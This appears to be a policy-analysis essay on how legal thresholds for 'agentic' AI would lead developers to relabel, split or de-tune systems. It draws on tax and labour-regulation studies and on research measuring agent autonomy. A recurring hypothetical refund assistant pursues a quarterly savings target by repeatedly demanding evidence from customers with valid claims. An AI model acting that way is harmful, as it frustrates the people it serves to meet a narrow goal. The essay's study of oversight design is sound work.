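If the duty costs *t* for each point above *T* instead of a fixed amount, a small reduction in agenticness always saves a little money. The developer therefore reduces it by *t*/*k*, or down to *T* if that is closer. If *t* is $500,000, the reduction is a quarter of a point. The table compares the two duties, with the developer's total cost (lost profit plus the duty) in brackets.

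| Level the developer prefers | Fixed duty of $1 million above *T* | Duty of $500,000 per point above *T* |
|---|---|---|
| *T* + 0.2 | Builds at *T* ($40,000) | Builds at *T* ($40,000) |
| *T* + 0.9 | Builds at *T* ($810,000) | Builds at *T* + 0.65 ($387,500) |
| *T* + 1.5 | Builds at *T* + 1.5 ($1 million) | Builds at *T* + 1.25 ($687,500) |
| *T* + 3 | Builds at *T* + 3 ($1 million) | Builds at *T* + 2.75 ($1,437,500) |

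If preferred levels are spread evenly, the cluster at *T* is only a quarter as large under the gradual duty as under the fixed duty. The gradual duty also gives developers of the most agentic systems some reason to make them less agentic, which the fixed duty does not. But the fixed duty has the stronger effect just above *T*, where it lowers the system in the second row by 0.9 points, compared with 0.25 under the gradual duty. Interface's claim that graded liability would encourage developers to limit autonomy is therefore right for systems well above a threshold and wrong for those close to it.

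In the model, a developer can get below *T* only by building a less agentic system. In practice, it may be able to relabel the system without changing it. Suppose relabeling costs $250,000 in legal advice and expected fines for every point the system is above *T*, because a false description is harder to defend the further it is from the truth. With the same *k* and *C* as before, developers now redesign only systems within a quarter of a point of *T*. They relabel systems between a quarter of a point and four points above *T*, and comply only beyond that. Avoidance extends four times as far above *T* as before, and nearly all of it is relabeling.

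### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law contains one of the best-studied thresholds of this kind. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other obligations. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on roughly 200,000 manufacturers. Normally, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it spiked at 49 employees and dropped sharply at 50. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to have exactly the same number for two years running (12%) than firms with 47 (4%) or 52 (2%).

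Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of the distribution that the obligations cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These totals include much more than the cost of avoidance. With flexible wages, the output lost because workers end up in the wrong firms is only about 0.02% of GDP, and nearly all the rest of the 1.3% is what firms above the threshold spend on complying. The 3.4% figure also includes losses from unemployment, which arises because French wages adjust only partly.

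Gourio and Roys, in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, fitted a different model to the same drop at 50. They found that the rules amount to a one-time cost of about a year's average salary plus a payroll tax of only 0.04%, and that removing them would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. The two estimates of the loss differ roughly tenfold, though they don't measure exactly the same thing. A spike shows that firms respond to a threshold, but not how much damage the response does.

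The spike in firms reporting 49 employees may not even show that firms stay small. Garicano and colleagues doubted that employers were lying about their size, citing heavy penalties and the 2,190 inspectors that the French state employed in 2009. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked by rebuilding each firm's headcount from social security records, which employers file separately for every worker. The spike at 49 disappeared in the rebuilt figures.

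Firms with 50 employees in the social security records were unusually likely to declare 49 to the tax authority, as were firms with 51, 52 and so on. Some firms declared 49 even when they were more than 20 employees over the threshold. If the social security records were simply inaccurate, there should have been similar spikes among firms that declared too many employees, but there were none.

Askenazy and colleagues also explain why firms could misreport their headcount undetected. The declared headcount rarely affects a firm's tax, so the tax authority does not check it. The works council rule legally depends on another measure, full-time equivalent staff, which employees and unions cannot calculate without seeing every contract. In practice, whether a firm had a works council depended on its declared headcount. The share of firms with one jumped from about 25% to 60% where declared headcount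 reached 50, but did not jump where actual full-time equivalent staff reached 50.

Garicano and colleagues had also tried a version of the social security data that the French statistics office had processed, and reported a fainter break at 50 employees and similar costs. The step-by-step pattern of under-reporting makes Askenazy and colleagues' interpretation more convincing. If they are right, the most famous example of firms limiting their growth to avoid regulation is largely a case of firms under-reporting how many people they employ.

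### Fuel economy and income tax

A threshold can cause avoidance even when it depends on a measurement that companies cannot simply declare. The US Gas Guzzler Tax depends on a car's rated fuel economy and rises in steps, so a slightly better rating can save the manufacturer a whole step of tax on every car. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers precisely manipulated ratings so that their models just qualified for better treatment, and that they did the same around the thresholds in mandatory fuel-economy labels.

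Fuel economy, unlike agenticness, has units and a standard test, but the bunching still happened. The units and test probably made it more exact, because engineers knew what figure they had to reach. This is a problem for supporters of a yes-or-no definition, because the retailer could use the clarity they value to work out which small change would take its refund assistant outside the law.

However, not everyone responds to a notch. In Pakistan, a person's income tax bracket used to set the rate on their whole income, so anyone who crossed into the next bracket owed more on every rupee. If, hypothetically, the rate rose from 5% to 10% above 100,000 rupees, a person who earned 100,000 would keep 95,000, while a person who earned 103,000 would keep 92,700. People earning between 100,000 and about 105,600 rupees would keep less than if they had earned exactly 100,000.

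Kleven and Waseem's *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013) used the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return from 2006 to 2009 to look for people in the income ranges where earning less would have left them with more money after tax. It found more taxpayers than expected just below every notch and fewer than expected just above. But the version of the study in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* reports that about 90% of wage earners in these ranges did nothing to get out of them, as did 50% to 80% of self-employed people, who can adjust or misreport their income more easily. Without inattention and the trouble of adjusting, the clusters below the notches would have been about ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed.

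AI developers probably resemble the self-employed more than the wage earners, and may be more responsive than either. Changing an agent's permissions is quick, and a company that pays lawyers to read a new statute is unlikely to overlook the threshold. Kleven and Waseem also found that the number of people in the losing ranges declined slowly. Little bunching in the first year of an agent law would therefore be weak evidence of how much there would be by the fifth.

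Another chapter of Waseem's thesis complicates the case for gradual duties. Pakistani companies pay either a tax on profits or a tax on turnover at a much lower rate, whichever is larger. For one large group of companies, the two were equal when reported profits were 1.43% of turnover. Exaggerating costs reduced a company's tax only while its reported profits were above that rate. The total tax did not jump at 1.43%, so there was no notch, yet companies clustered there sharply. Waseem calculates that the incentive to change real production was far too small to explain this, so most of the companies must have been adjusting their reported costs.

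A duty of *t* for every point of agenticness above *T* creates much the same temptation to under-report. Each point the developer leaves out of its report saves money, but only until the reported level falls to *T*. The small cluster in the model depends on honest reporting. If under-reporting is cheap, a gradual duty could also produce a large cluster.

### Hiring software in New York

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which regulates hiring software, is the closest test so far of a yes-or-no label for AI. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify applicants. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies solely on its score or ranking, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions,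 including a person's. So the label depends on how much human judgement comes between the software and the decision, as a human-approval test for AI agents would.

Very few employers have declared themselves covered. In the trade report *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found audit results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. Wright and colleagues (2024) then ran a larger search, described in *Null Compliance*, in which 155 students posed as job seekers and examined 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

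Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. When two firms use the same software, the law can cover one because it lets the score outweigh everything else, and not the other because it says its recruiters consider many factors equally. The law gives nobody a formal way to challenge an employer's decision. Enforcement relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. An applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required.

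For the same reason, the study cannot show how much avoidance there was. An employer without a published audit might not use hiring software, might never have heard of the law, might have classified its tool as exempt, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has no duty under it. The study is good evidence that self-classification hides avoidance, but only suggestive evidence that avoidance was common.

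Nearly all the published audits reported an impact ratio above 0.8. This ratio compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, and US employers and agencies often treat a value below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Companies with worse results may have decided not to publish their audits.

Publishing a bad audit could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, so *C* includes that risk as well as the auditor's fee. The penalty for not complying was a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate could reach $547,500 a year in theory. In practice, the expected fine was much lower. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because of how the city handled complaints and because its own compliance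 reviews were inaccurate. An agent law that requires companies to publish test results would give them the same reason to stay outside its definition, whatever the tests cost.

### What AI law has tested so far

Nobody has yet observed bunching around a legal definition of an agent, because no major jurisdiction attaches costly duties to such a definition. The prediction that developers would bunch below an agent threshold is an inference from other fields.

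A developer could stay below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations by planning a slightly smaller training run. The economic studies of payrolls, cars and taxes do not show whether AI developers do this, but the economic model suggests that the incentive is strongest for a smaller company whose next AI model would be just over the threshold. A leading company that needs several times 10²⁵ operations to compete would lose far more by cutting back than by complying.

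A group of models just below 10²⁵ would still be hard to interpret. Few companies train models on that scale, so there is no smooth distribution to compare the group with, whereas there is one for French firms. Budgets and the supply of chips also limit training runs, and better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. The threshold also isn't strict, because the presumption is rebuttable and the European Commission can designate smaller models. A developer that stops just short of it is therefore probably exempt, but not certainly.

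Even a clear result for training compute would be of limited help. Computation leaves invoices and hardware logs, and developers cannot reduce it after training a model, but they can change how agentic a product is, or appears to be, at any time.

### Relabelling, splitting and reducing autonomy

A developer can get below an agent threshold by relabelling the system, splitting it into parts or making it less autonomous. All three produce the same cluster of systems just below the threshold in a regulator's statistics. For the same reason, economists who studied a spike in the number of French firms just below a regulatory size threshold disagreed about whether firms had actually shrunk.

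Relabelling leaves the system as it is. The retailer could describe configuration C, which pursues a lower refund bill over a whole quarter, as a tool that settles individual claims. Or it could add a clerk who approves every payment without reading it. The French and New York evidence suggests that companies readily relabel their systems when they classify themselves and nobody checks.

One remedy, suggested by Askenazy and colleagues' method, is to compare what a company declares with records kept for another reason. The retailer's payment provider would know how many refunds went out, and the scaffold's logs would show when somebody approved them. If one clerk approved 40 refunds a minute, the retailer could hardly claim that a person was deciding.

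Splitting a system keeps its behaviour but spreads it over several systems, none of which meets the definition alone. Suppose the retailer divides C in two. Each night, a language model reads the claims and writes a file of recommended payments and messages. In the morning, an ordinary script makes the payments, sends the messages and saves the results, which the model reads the following night. The retailer could argue that the model only writes text and the script only follows fixed rules, although together they do what C did.

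French firms can split too, by dividing a company of 60 into two subsidiaries of 30. Garicano and colleagues found that splitting could not explain the whole spike, because the spike also appeared among independent firms. But the break at 50 was less pronounced when they counted subsidiaries with the same owner as one firm, so some groups may have split to avoid the rules. A French company that splits has to file separate accounts, show that the parts operate independently and accept some loss of control. Splitting software involves none of that paperwork, so it is likely to be more common.

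To stop developers from avoiding the label by splitting a system into several programs, a legislature could treat programs as one system if they share a goal or pass results to each other. Drafters would need to limit this rule, since most of a company's software passes results to other software. Some definitions reserve "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents, and a developer could avoid those definitions by merging its agents into one.

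Reducing autonomy is different because it may be what the legislature hoped for. If the retailer removes C's quarterly target and clears its memory after each claim, C becomes B, and customers with valid claims no longer face weeks of increasingly clever requests for evidence. Something similar may have happened in New York. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported on employers' caution there. If those employers stopped letting software decide who advanced, the law changed how they hired without producing an audit.

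Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on what the duties would have achieved. In the model, a developer that prefers *T* + 0.9 saves $190,000 by spending $810,000 on redesign to avoid a $1 million duty. If the duty is for testing, the developer releases a less agentic system that nobody has tested. Society gains only if this system does less than $190,000 more harm than the tested, more agentic one would have. That seems likely for a system that pays small refunds, but an untested system that controls industrial equipment and falls just under the threshold could easily be worse than the tested one.

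The reduction also has to be in the characteristic that causes the harm. If the label covered only assistants that pay customers without approval, the retailer could keep the quarterly target and have a clerk properly check every payment. C would then be less agentic in one respect and outside the law, but it could still ask each customer for a second photograph.

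## Whether grading removes the cliff or creates more of them

A tiered scheme still has thresholds, and each one is a notch. Suppose a legislature replaces the single $1 million duty at *T* with four duties of $250,000, which start at *T*, *T* + 2, *T* + 4 and *T* + 6. A developer whose system scores just above any of these levels can save $250,000 by making it slightly less agentic.

In general, let there be *n* steps that each cost *C*/*n*. By the same reasoning as for a single threshold, a developer redesigns any system less than *w* above a step, where

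*w* = √(2*C*/(*nk*))

With *C* at $1 million and *k* at $2 million, *w* is one point for a single step and half a point for each of four. If developers would otherwise build *m* systems per point of the scale, the steps lead them to alter *mnw* systems in total. This total equals *m*√(2*nC*/*k*), which grows with the square root of *n*, so developers alter twice as many systems with four steps as with one.

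The lost value, by contrast, falls as the number of steps *n* grows. A system that starts *x* above a step loses *kx*²/2 when its developer lowers it to the step. Adding up these losses from *x* = 0 to *x* = *w* gives *mkw*³/6 for each step. Since *w*³ shrinks faster than *n* grows, the total falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the loss with four steps is half the loss with one. The table assumes 60 systems per point.

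| | One step of $1 million | Four steps of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems altered | 60 | 120 |
| Average loss per altered system | $333,000 | $83,000 |
| Total value lost | $20 million | $10 million |
| Total reduction in agenticness | 30 points | 30 points |

So the four steps achieve the same total reduction at half the cost. They also impose less than the full $1 million duty on systems between *T* and *T* + 6, which is a benefit only if those systems didn't need the full duty.

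These results assume an even spread of systems, honest scores, and steps at least half a point apart, so that no developer gains by dropping two steps at once. An uneven spread could reverse the saving. If hundreds of companies use the same commercial scaffold and their systems score slightly above one step, that step could cause more redesign than the other three together. The model also leaves out any fixed cost of redesign, and including one would favor tiers. If every redesign took $300,000 of staff time before it changed anything, nobody would redesign to save $250,000, but some developers would to save $1 million.

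Relabelling follows a different pattern. When false descriptions cost $250,000 a point, avoidance reaches four points above a single threshold. With four smaller duties, it reaches one point above each of the four steps, so the total is still four points.

### Two schemes with many steps

*Buenas Notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a review of thresholds in tax systems, explains why it is wasteful for carmakers to adjust their cars to the steps of the US Gas Guzzler Tax. Suppose an extra mile per gallon is worth $800 to society, so an extra tenth is worth $80. If that tenth takes a car over a step, it saves $800 in tax on average, so a carmaker may spend nearly $800 on an improvement worth $80. Slemrod and Sallee calculated that these adjustments caused a net loss five times as large as the gain that a smooth incentive of $800 per mile per gallon would have produced.

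Japan's fuel-economy rules are a partial test of what happens when a regulator adds steps. The required fuel economy falls in steps as a car's weight rises, so a carmaker can get an easier target by making the car heavier. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used data on all new models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of models at each weight, excluding the thresholds, and counted how many more models than the curve predicted were exactly at each threshold.

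Under the old schedule, most steps were 250 kg wide. At 1,520 kg the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre, and the number of models at that weight was nearly four times what the curve predicted. Overall, carmakers made about 10% of models heavier, by 110 kg on average. In 2009 the government introduced a schedule with more steps, most about 120 kg wide, and the clusters moved to the new thresholds.

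In the model, more steps alter more cars. But Ito and Sallee's estimates for the individual thresholds add up to only about 6% of car models under the new schedule, with an average weight increase of about 60 kg. The fall from the old schedule is weak evidence, because carmakers redesign a model only every few years and the data end two years before the new standard became binding. The method also assumes that no car moves up by more than one step, which makes the estimated increases smaller when the steps are narrower. The more reliable finding is that carmakers bunched at nearly every threshold under both schedules.

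### Combining four scores into one

Fuel economy and weight are each measured with a single number, but Chan and colleagues' account of agenticness has four characteristics. A law with a single set of tiers needs a rule for combining the four.

Suppose assessors score systems from 1 to 4 on underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and planning horizon, in that order. System X pays small insurance claims instantly under detailed instructions and scores (1, 4, 1, 1). System Y is a research assistant that plans its own work for a week, gives a person a memo and scores (3, 1, 2, 3).

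| Rule | X | Y | More agentic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 9 | Y |
| Product | 4 | 18 | Y |
| Maximum | 4 | 3 | X |

Each way of combining the scores rests on an assumption about how harm arises. Adding them treats each characteristic as a separate source of danger, and lets a low score on one offset a high score on another. Multiplying them implies that the characteristics amplify one another, so that a long plan matters more when the system can also act on it. Chan and colleagues remark that the characteristics increase agency especially in combination, which gives some support to this view. Using only the highest score suits a legislature that thinks one extreme characteristic is enough to cause serious harm, whatever the others are.

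Yes-or-no definitions also involve a choice between letting a system's weakest or strongest capability decide its status. The June version of SB 1106 required all three capabilities, so the weakest one decided. Under the Center for AI and Digital Policy's alternative, any one of three functions is enough, which makes the strongest decisive.

Existing security schemes combine ratings in different ways. US federal agencies rate an information system as low, moderate or high risk for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest rating becomes the rating of the whole system, as Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* sets out. *Selecting security control baselines* calls this the "high water mark" and says it determines which security controls apply. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, adds up scores when it rates weaknesses in AI agents. According to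 the security company Spektion, assessors score ten factors, including autonomy, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The total then raises the weakness's ordinary severity score, which runs up to 10.

For example, suppose attackers already exploit a weakness with an ordinary score of 6, and nobody has mitigated it. If the ten factors total 7.5, the formula adds (10 − 6) × 0.75 = 3, which gives 9.0, or "critical". Lowering any one factor by half a point reduces the result to 8.8, which is "high".

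The sum and the product also depend on how the drafters number the levels. If the levels run from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, X and Y both have a product of zero and the large gap between them disappears. If drafters believe each level is ten times as dangerous as the one below, they might number the levels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. X then has a sum of 1,003 and Y has 211, so their ranking by sum reverses. The definitions of the four characteristics don't determine which numbering is right. The ranking by maximum stays the same if all four scales are renumbered in the same way, but it still assumes that a 4 for directness is as serious as a 4 for planning.

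A legislature could avoid formulas and let officials weigh the factors, but this may only postpone the problem. Slemrod's example is the twenty-factor test that US tax rules use to separate employees from independent contractors. Over time, rulings clarify which combinations of factors fall on which side of the line, and he expects bunching to follow.

### Changing whichever dimension is cheapest

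A combined score lets developers choose how to get below a threshold. If heavy duties begin at a sum of 8, Y, which scores 9, has to lose two points to avoid them. Shortening its planning horizon costs $20,000 a point, because engineers only have to clear the assistant's memory more often. Lowering any other characteristic costs $200,000 a point. The developer cuts the planning score from 3 to 1 for $40,000 and avoids the duties, while the assistant chooses its methods as freely as before.

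A maximum rule, under which the duties begin when any score reaches 3, makes this harder. To avoid the duties, Y's developer has to reduce both underspecification and planning by a point, which costs $220,000. X's developer has to reduce directness from 4 to 2, which a legislature worried about instant payments would probably welcome. But the rule gives neither developer any reason to reduce a characteristic that is already below the threshold.

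Another part of the Japanese study shows firms choosing between two dimensions in this way. In 2009 the government began to pay buyers about $1,000 for any model that was efficient enough for its weight. A carmaker could qualify by improving fuel economy, by adding weight to reach an easier target, or both. Ito and Sallee matched 675 models sold in both 2008 and 2012. Models that gained the subsidy usually ended up just above the qualifying line, and most of the ordinary cars among them had become both more efficient and heavier. The target for very small cars, known as kei-cars, hardly changed with weight, and most of those that qualified became more efficient and slightly lighter.

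The cheapest change can also do harm. Heavier cars are more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the added weight under the old schedule would cause 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's five million new cars. In the refund example, the retailer could shorten configuration C's planning horizon by clearing its memory every night. The assistant might then forget that a customer had already sent a photograph of the broken kettle, and ask for it again.

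The study is also evidence for varying the duty. Ito and Sallee used the carmakers' choices to estimate what it costs to change weight and fuel economy, and simulated three policies that save the same amount of fuel. If every model had to comply, the weight-based standard cost $1,843 per car, of which $524 came from added weight. A uniform standard cost $3,590, because it required very large changes to some models and none to others. A uniform standard with trading, under which carmakers that beat the target can sell credits to those that miss it, cost $731. These figures come from the 2014 working paper. High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, reports that in the published version the weight-based system costs twice as much as a uniform standard with trading, but less than a uniform standard alone.

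Trading is unlikely to work for agents. A litre of petrol saved in one car makes up for a litre burned in another, but one company's careful testing doesn't protect the customers of a company that skipped its tests. Without trading, the simulation supports some variation in duties, even though firms will distort whatever attribute the duties depend on.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to give each dimension its own duties, as the mixed design does. Y's developer could then avoid the planning duties by clearing the memory, but would still owe any duties based on underspecification. If the shorter horizon really reduces the harm that the planning duties address, the developer has done what the legislature wanted.

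Separate duties for each dimension create more thresholds. With four dimensions and three thresholds each, a company has to check its system against twelve. Separate duties can also miss harm that comes from a combination, such as moderately direct action together with a moderately long plan. And the weighting problem can return within a dimension. Engin and Hand propose to measure decision authority as a weighted combination of components such as who can override the system, who gives final approval and who controls resources. A company could then look for the component that is cheapest to change.

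Regulators can instead publish a lookup table that assigns a tier to every combination of scores, as some do for drones. A table needs no arithmetic, so it doesn't matter how the levels are numbered, and drafters can put X and Y in whichever tiers their evidence suggests. But four dimensions with four levels each produce 256 cells. Using only two dimensions would cut that to 16 and would leave out the other two. The boundary between tiers is still a notch, and the Japanese subsidy, which depended on two dimensions, suggests that developers will look for the cheapest way to cross it.

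A continuous fee removes the notches. Germany has shown that a government can run such a schedule. According to Slemrod, its marginal income tax rate in 2010 rose steadily from 14% to 24% between €8,004 and €13,469, and some observers think that filing software makes this manageable. Income is already a number, but a fee on agenticness would need a score that combines several measures, and developers would still gain by lowering whichever measure is easiest to lower. Similarly, the US fuel-economy target falls smoothly as cars get larger, and Ito and Sallee's theory predicts that carmakers will still enlarge their cars to get an easier target.

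A continuous fee also gives everyone a reason to dispute their score. Slemrod compares it to marking students out of 100, which gives every student a reason to ask for a higher mark. With letter grades, only students close to a boundary have a reason to ask, though they complain more vigorously. A regulator that has to score thousands of refund assistants might reasonably prefer to have fewer disputes, even if each one is more bitter.

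Engin and Hand suggest combining the two approaches, with fixed risk tiers for the basic requirements and oversight that varies within each tier. This could shrink the jump at each boundary between tiers, but only if the strictest oversight in one tier nearly matched the lightest in the next.

### Duties that have to start all at once

Duties to register and disclose can't increase gradually, but they cost little, so the notches they create are small. Licences, bans and requirements to get approval before launch also take effect all at once. Waiting for approval could delay a product by months, so this is the duty most likely to cause avoidance.

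Even duties that can increase smoothly, such as testing, may have a high starting cost. If building a simulated shop for the refund assistant costs $80,000 and each simulated week costs another $2,000, a rule that requires one week of testing for each point above *T* creates a notch of $82,000 at the first point. A regulator could reduce that notch by providing a shared simulator.

A regulator can phase in a duty that can't be divided, such as a full audit, by selecting systems at random and making selection more likely as the score rises. Suppose an audit costs $200,000, and the chance of one rises steadily from 5% for a system one point above *T* to 50% for a system ten points above. The expected cost then rises by $10,000 a point, with no jump anywhere. But a small company selected for an audit would still have to find $200,000, so the regulator would probably need to pay for the audits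 and recover the money through a fee that also rises by $10,000 a point.

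## Measuring how directly a system acts and how loosely it is instructed

If legal duties rise with a score, two assessors of the same system should arrive at roughly the same score. Of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, directness of impact looks the easiest to assess because much of it depends on settings an engineer can look up. Underspecification is harder because it depends on the instructions people give and what the model does with them.

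### What code and settings reveal

An inspector can learn a good deal about refund assistant B by reading its scaffold, without running it. The list of tools includes a payment service, and the approval settings contain the $100 limit. The environment settings determine whether the assistant runs on an isolated machine or on the retailer's live systems. The scaffold may also limit how often it calls the model for one claim. The logging settings determine how much of the assistant's actions a supervisor could reconstruct afterwards.

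In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can rate such facts consistently. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and defined three levels of autonomy for each of five attributes. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, concern the system's impact, and the other three concern oversight. For most attributes, the rater starts from a setting in the code, such as the one that controls whether the agent always asks for human input, never asks, or asks only about when to stop.

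Three researchers scored ten applications. Five were the projects with the most stars on the code-sharing site GitHub among those that depend on AutoGen, and the researchers chose the other five because they considered them significant. The table describes each level and gives, in brackets, how many applications received it in the final scores, which the three researchers agreed on together.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
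|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Preset tools (2) | Can run any code (8) |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (1) | An isolated container that protects the host machine (2) | Unconstrained (7) |
| Orchestration (how the agents interact) | Fixed in advance (2) | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges (5) | No limit (3) |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about stopping (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
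| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

Half of the applications could run any code outside a container without consulting anyone. Developers had usually kept AutoGen's default settings, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container. If developers elsewhere also usually keep the defaults, a regulator could influence many agents through the few organisations that write the frameworks.

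### What a kappa of 0.30 means

Overall, the three raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. Kappa measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of pairs of ratings that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*Trace2Eval* (2026), a paper on evaluating coding agents, gives this formula for Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa has the same form but allows more than two raters. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

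Suppose the raters used all three levels equally often. Two of them would then match by chance a third of the time. A kappa of 0.64 would mean that they matched 1/3 + 0.64 × 2/3 of the time, or about 76%. The kappa for actions was only 0.30, which would mean that they matched about 53% of the time.

But the levels were far from equally common. In the final scores for actions, eight applications were at the highest level and two were at the middle one. If the individual raters used the levels in those proportions, two of them would match by chance 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they matched about 78% of the time. The next table gives both percentages for every attribute, but only the kappas are the study's results.

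| Attribute | Kappa | Agreement if the levels were equally common | Agreement if raters used the levels as often as the final scores do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 78% | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | 77% | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 73% | 82% |
| Observability | 0.47 | 65% | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 53% | 78% |

On the second assumption, the raters agreed about actions nearly as often as about orchestration. Kappa falls when one rating dominates, as *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) also mentions, so the low kappa for actions does not prove that the raters often disagreed. But almost every application could run anything, so the sample offers little evidence that the raters could tell such an agent from one with a few preset tools. Ten applications are also too few to estimate any of these kappas precisely.

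### What an inspector can miss

Cihon and colleagues think actions were hard to rate because some of an application's abilities can come from outside AutoGen. The main setting they checked controls whether AutoGen itself may execute code. A developer can switch that off and still write custom tools or add a second framework, which the rater also has to find and understand. In the refund assistant, a tool called "resolve claim" might contain the command that sends the money.

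The other attributes had similar problems. A container prevents an agent from damaging the machine it runs on, but the agent may still reach other companies' systems over the internet. The refund assistant, for example, could pay customers from inside a container. Raters also struggled to distinguish logs that help a developer fix errors from information that helps a user supervise the agent.

Even the setting for human input can be misleading. When it is set to "always", AutoGen prompts for input after every step, but the agent may continue after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply. Two of the ten applications also kept a person in one conversation while several other agents worked without human involvement. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find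 information. They say the answer may depend on which actions need approval, but their three levels do not record this.

Some facts about an agent are not in its code. Cihon and colleagues list behaviour that emerges only in use, the agent's adjustments to what users say, dependence on outside data and services, and the gradual effects of the agent's actions on its surroundings. Configuration C's second request for a photograph, which appears nowhere in the retailer's code, is an example of behaviour that emerges only in use.

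An assessment of an agent's code may depend more on finding the relevant files than on who reads them. Naik and colleagues had language models judge 30 public agent projects on 40 engineering safeguards, including limits on how long an agent can run and control over consequential actions. These judgments measure how well an agent is built rather than how autonomous it is, but both kinds of assessment require much of the same information. The models received a median of 11 files per project, while the median project had about 134. For 12 of the 30 projects, they could not determine the project's level because a necessary file, such as the one that sets the step limit, was not among those selected.

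When Naik and colleagues had new judges rate the same files, 27 of the 30 projects got the same level (kappa 0.79). In a comparison where the selection of files had changed for most projects, only 11 of 22 did (kappa 0.09). All the judges were models from one family, so human inspectors might do better or worse. Naik and colleagues also warn that developers could satisfy a check in name only, for example by setting a very high limit on steps or using an approval function that approves everything by default.

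Classifying one tool at a time is a narrower task. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) used a language model to sort 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. Human validators agreed with the model on 81% of the tools they checked (kappa 0.7). This distinction would separate configuration A, whose order lookup only reads data, from configuration B, which can make payments.

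Agreement was lower on whether tools work in a constrained environment, such as one company's ordering system, or an open one, such as the web. The validators matched the model 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3. Stein also rated bundles of tools on how directly they handle payments. The scale runs from showing an invoice to creating a payment request, paying through a third party, and paying directly. Agreement was 83% and kappa 0.42, so the two figures again give rather different impressions.

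Lists of tools are also becoming less informative. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to tools that change something rose from 27% to 65%, largely because of general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. An inspector who finds "browser" on the list cannot tell whether the agent reads web pages or buys things on them. Stein adds that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it rather than on its tools.

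### How much autonomy people allow in practice

A configuration file shows what a system may do, and records of use can show how people actually supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. One is sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which researchers can follow from beginning to end. The other is a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from systems that customers built on Anthropic's models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link the calls into sequences.

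Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious work.

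Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so the approval settings alone could understate how much they supervise. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

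How independently an agent acts also depends on its own behaviour. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so two users with identical settings but different tasks could see very different amounts of independent action. Anthropic accordingly treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product's design, rather than a fixed property of a system. It advises governments against requiring people to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that advice, but its data also give a reason for it.

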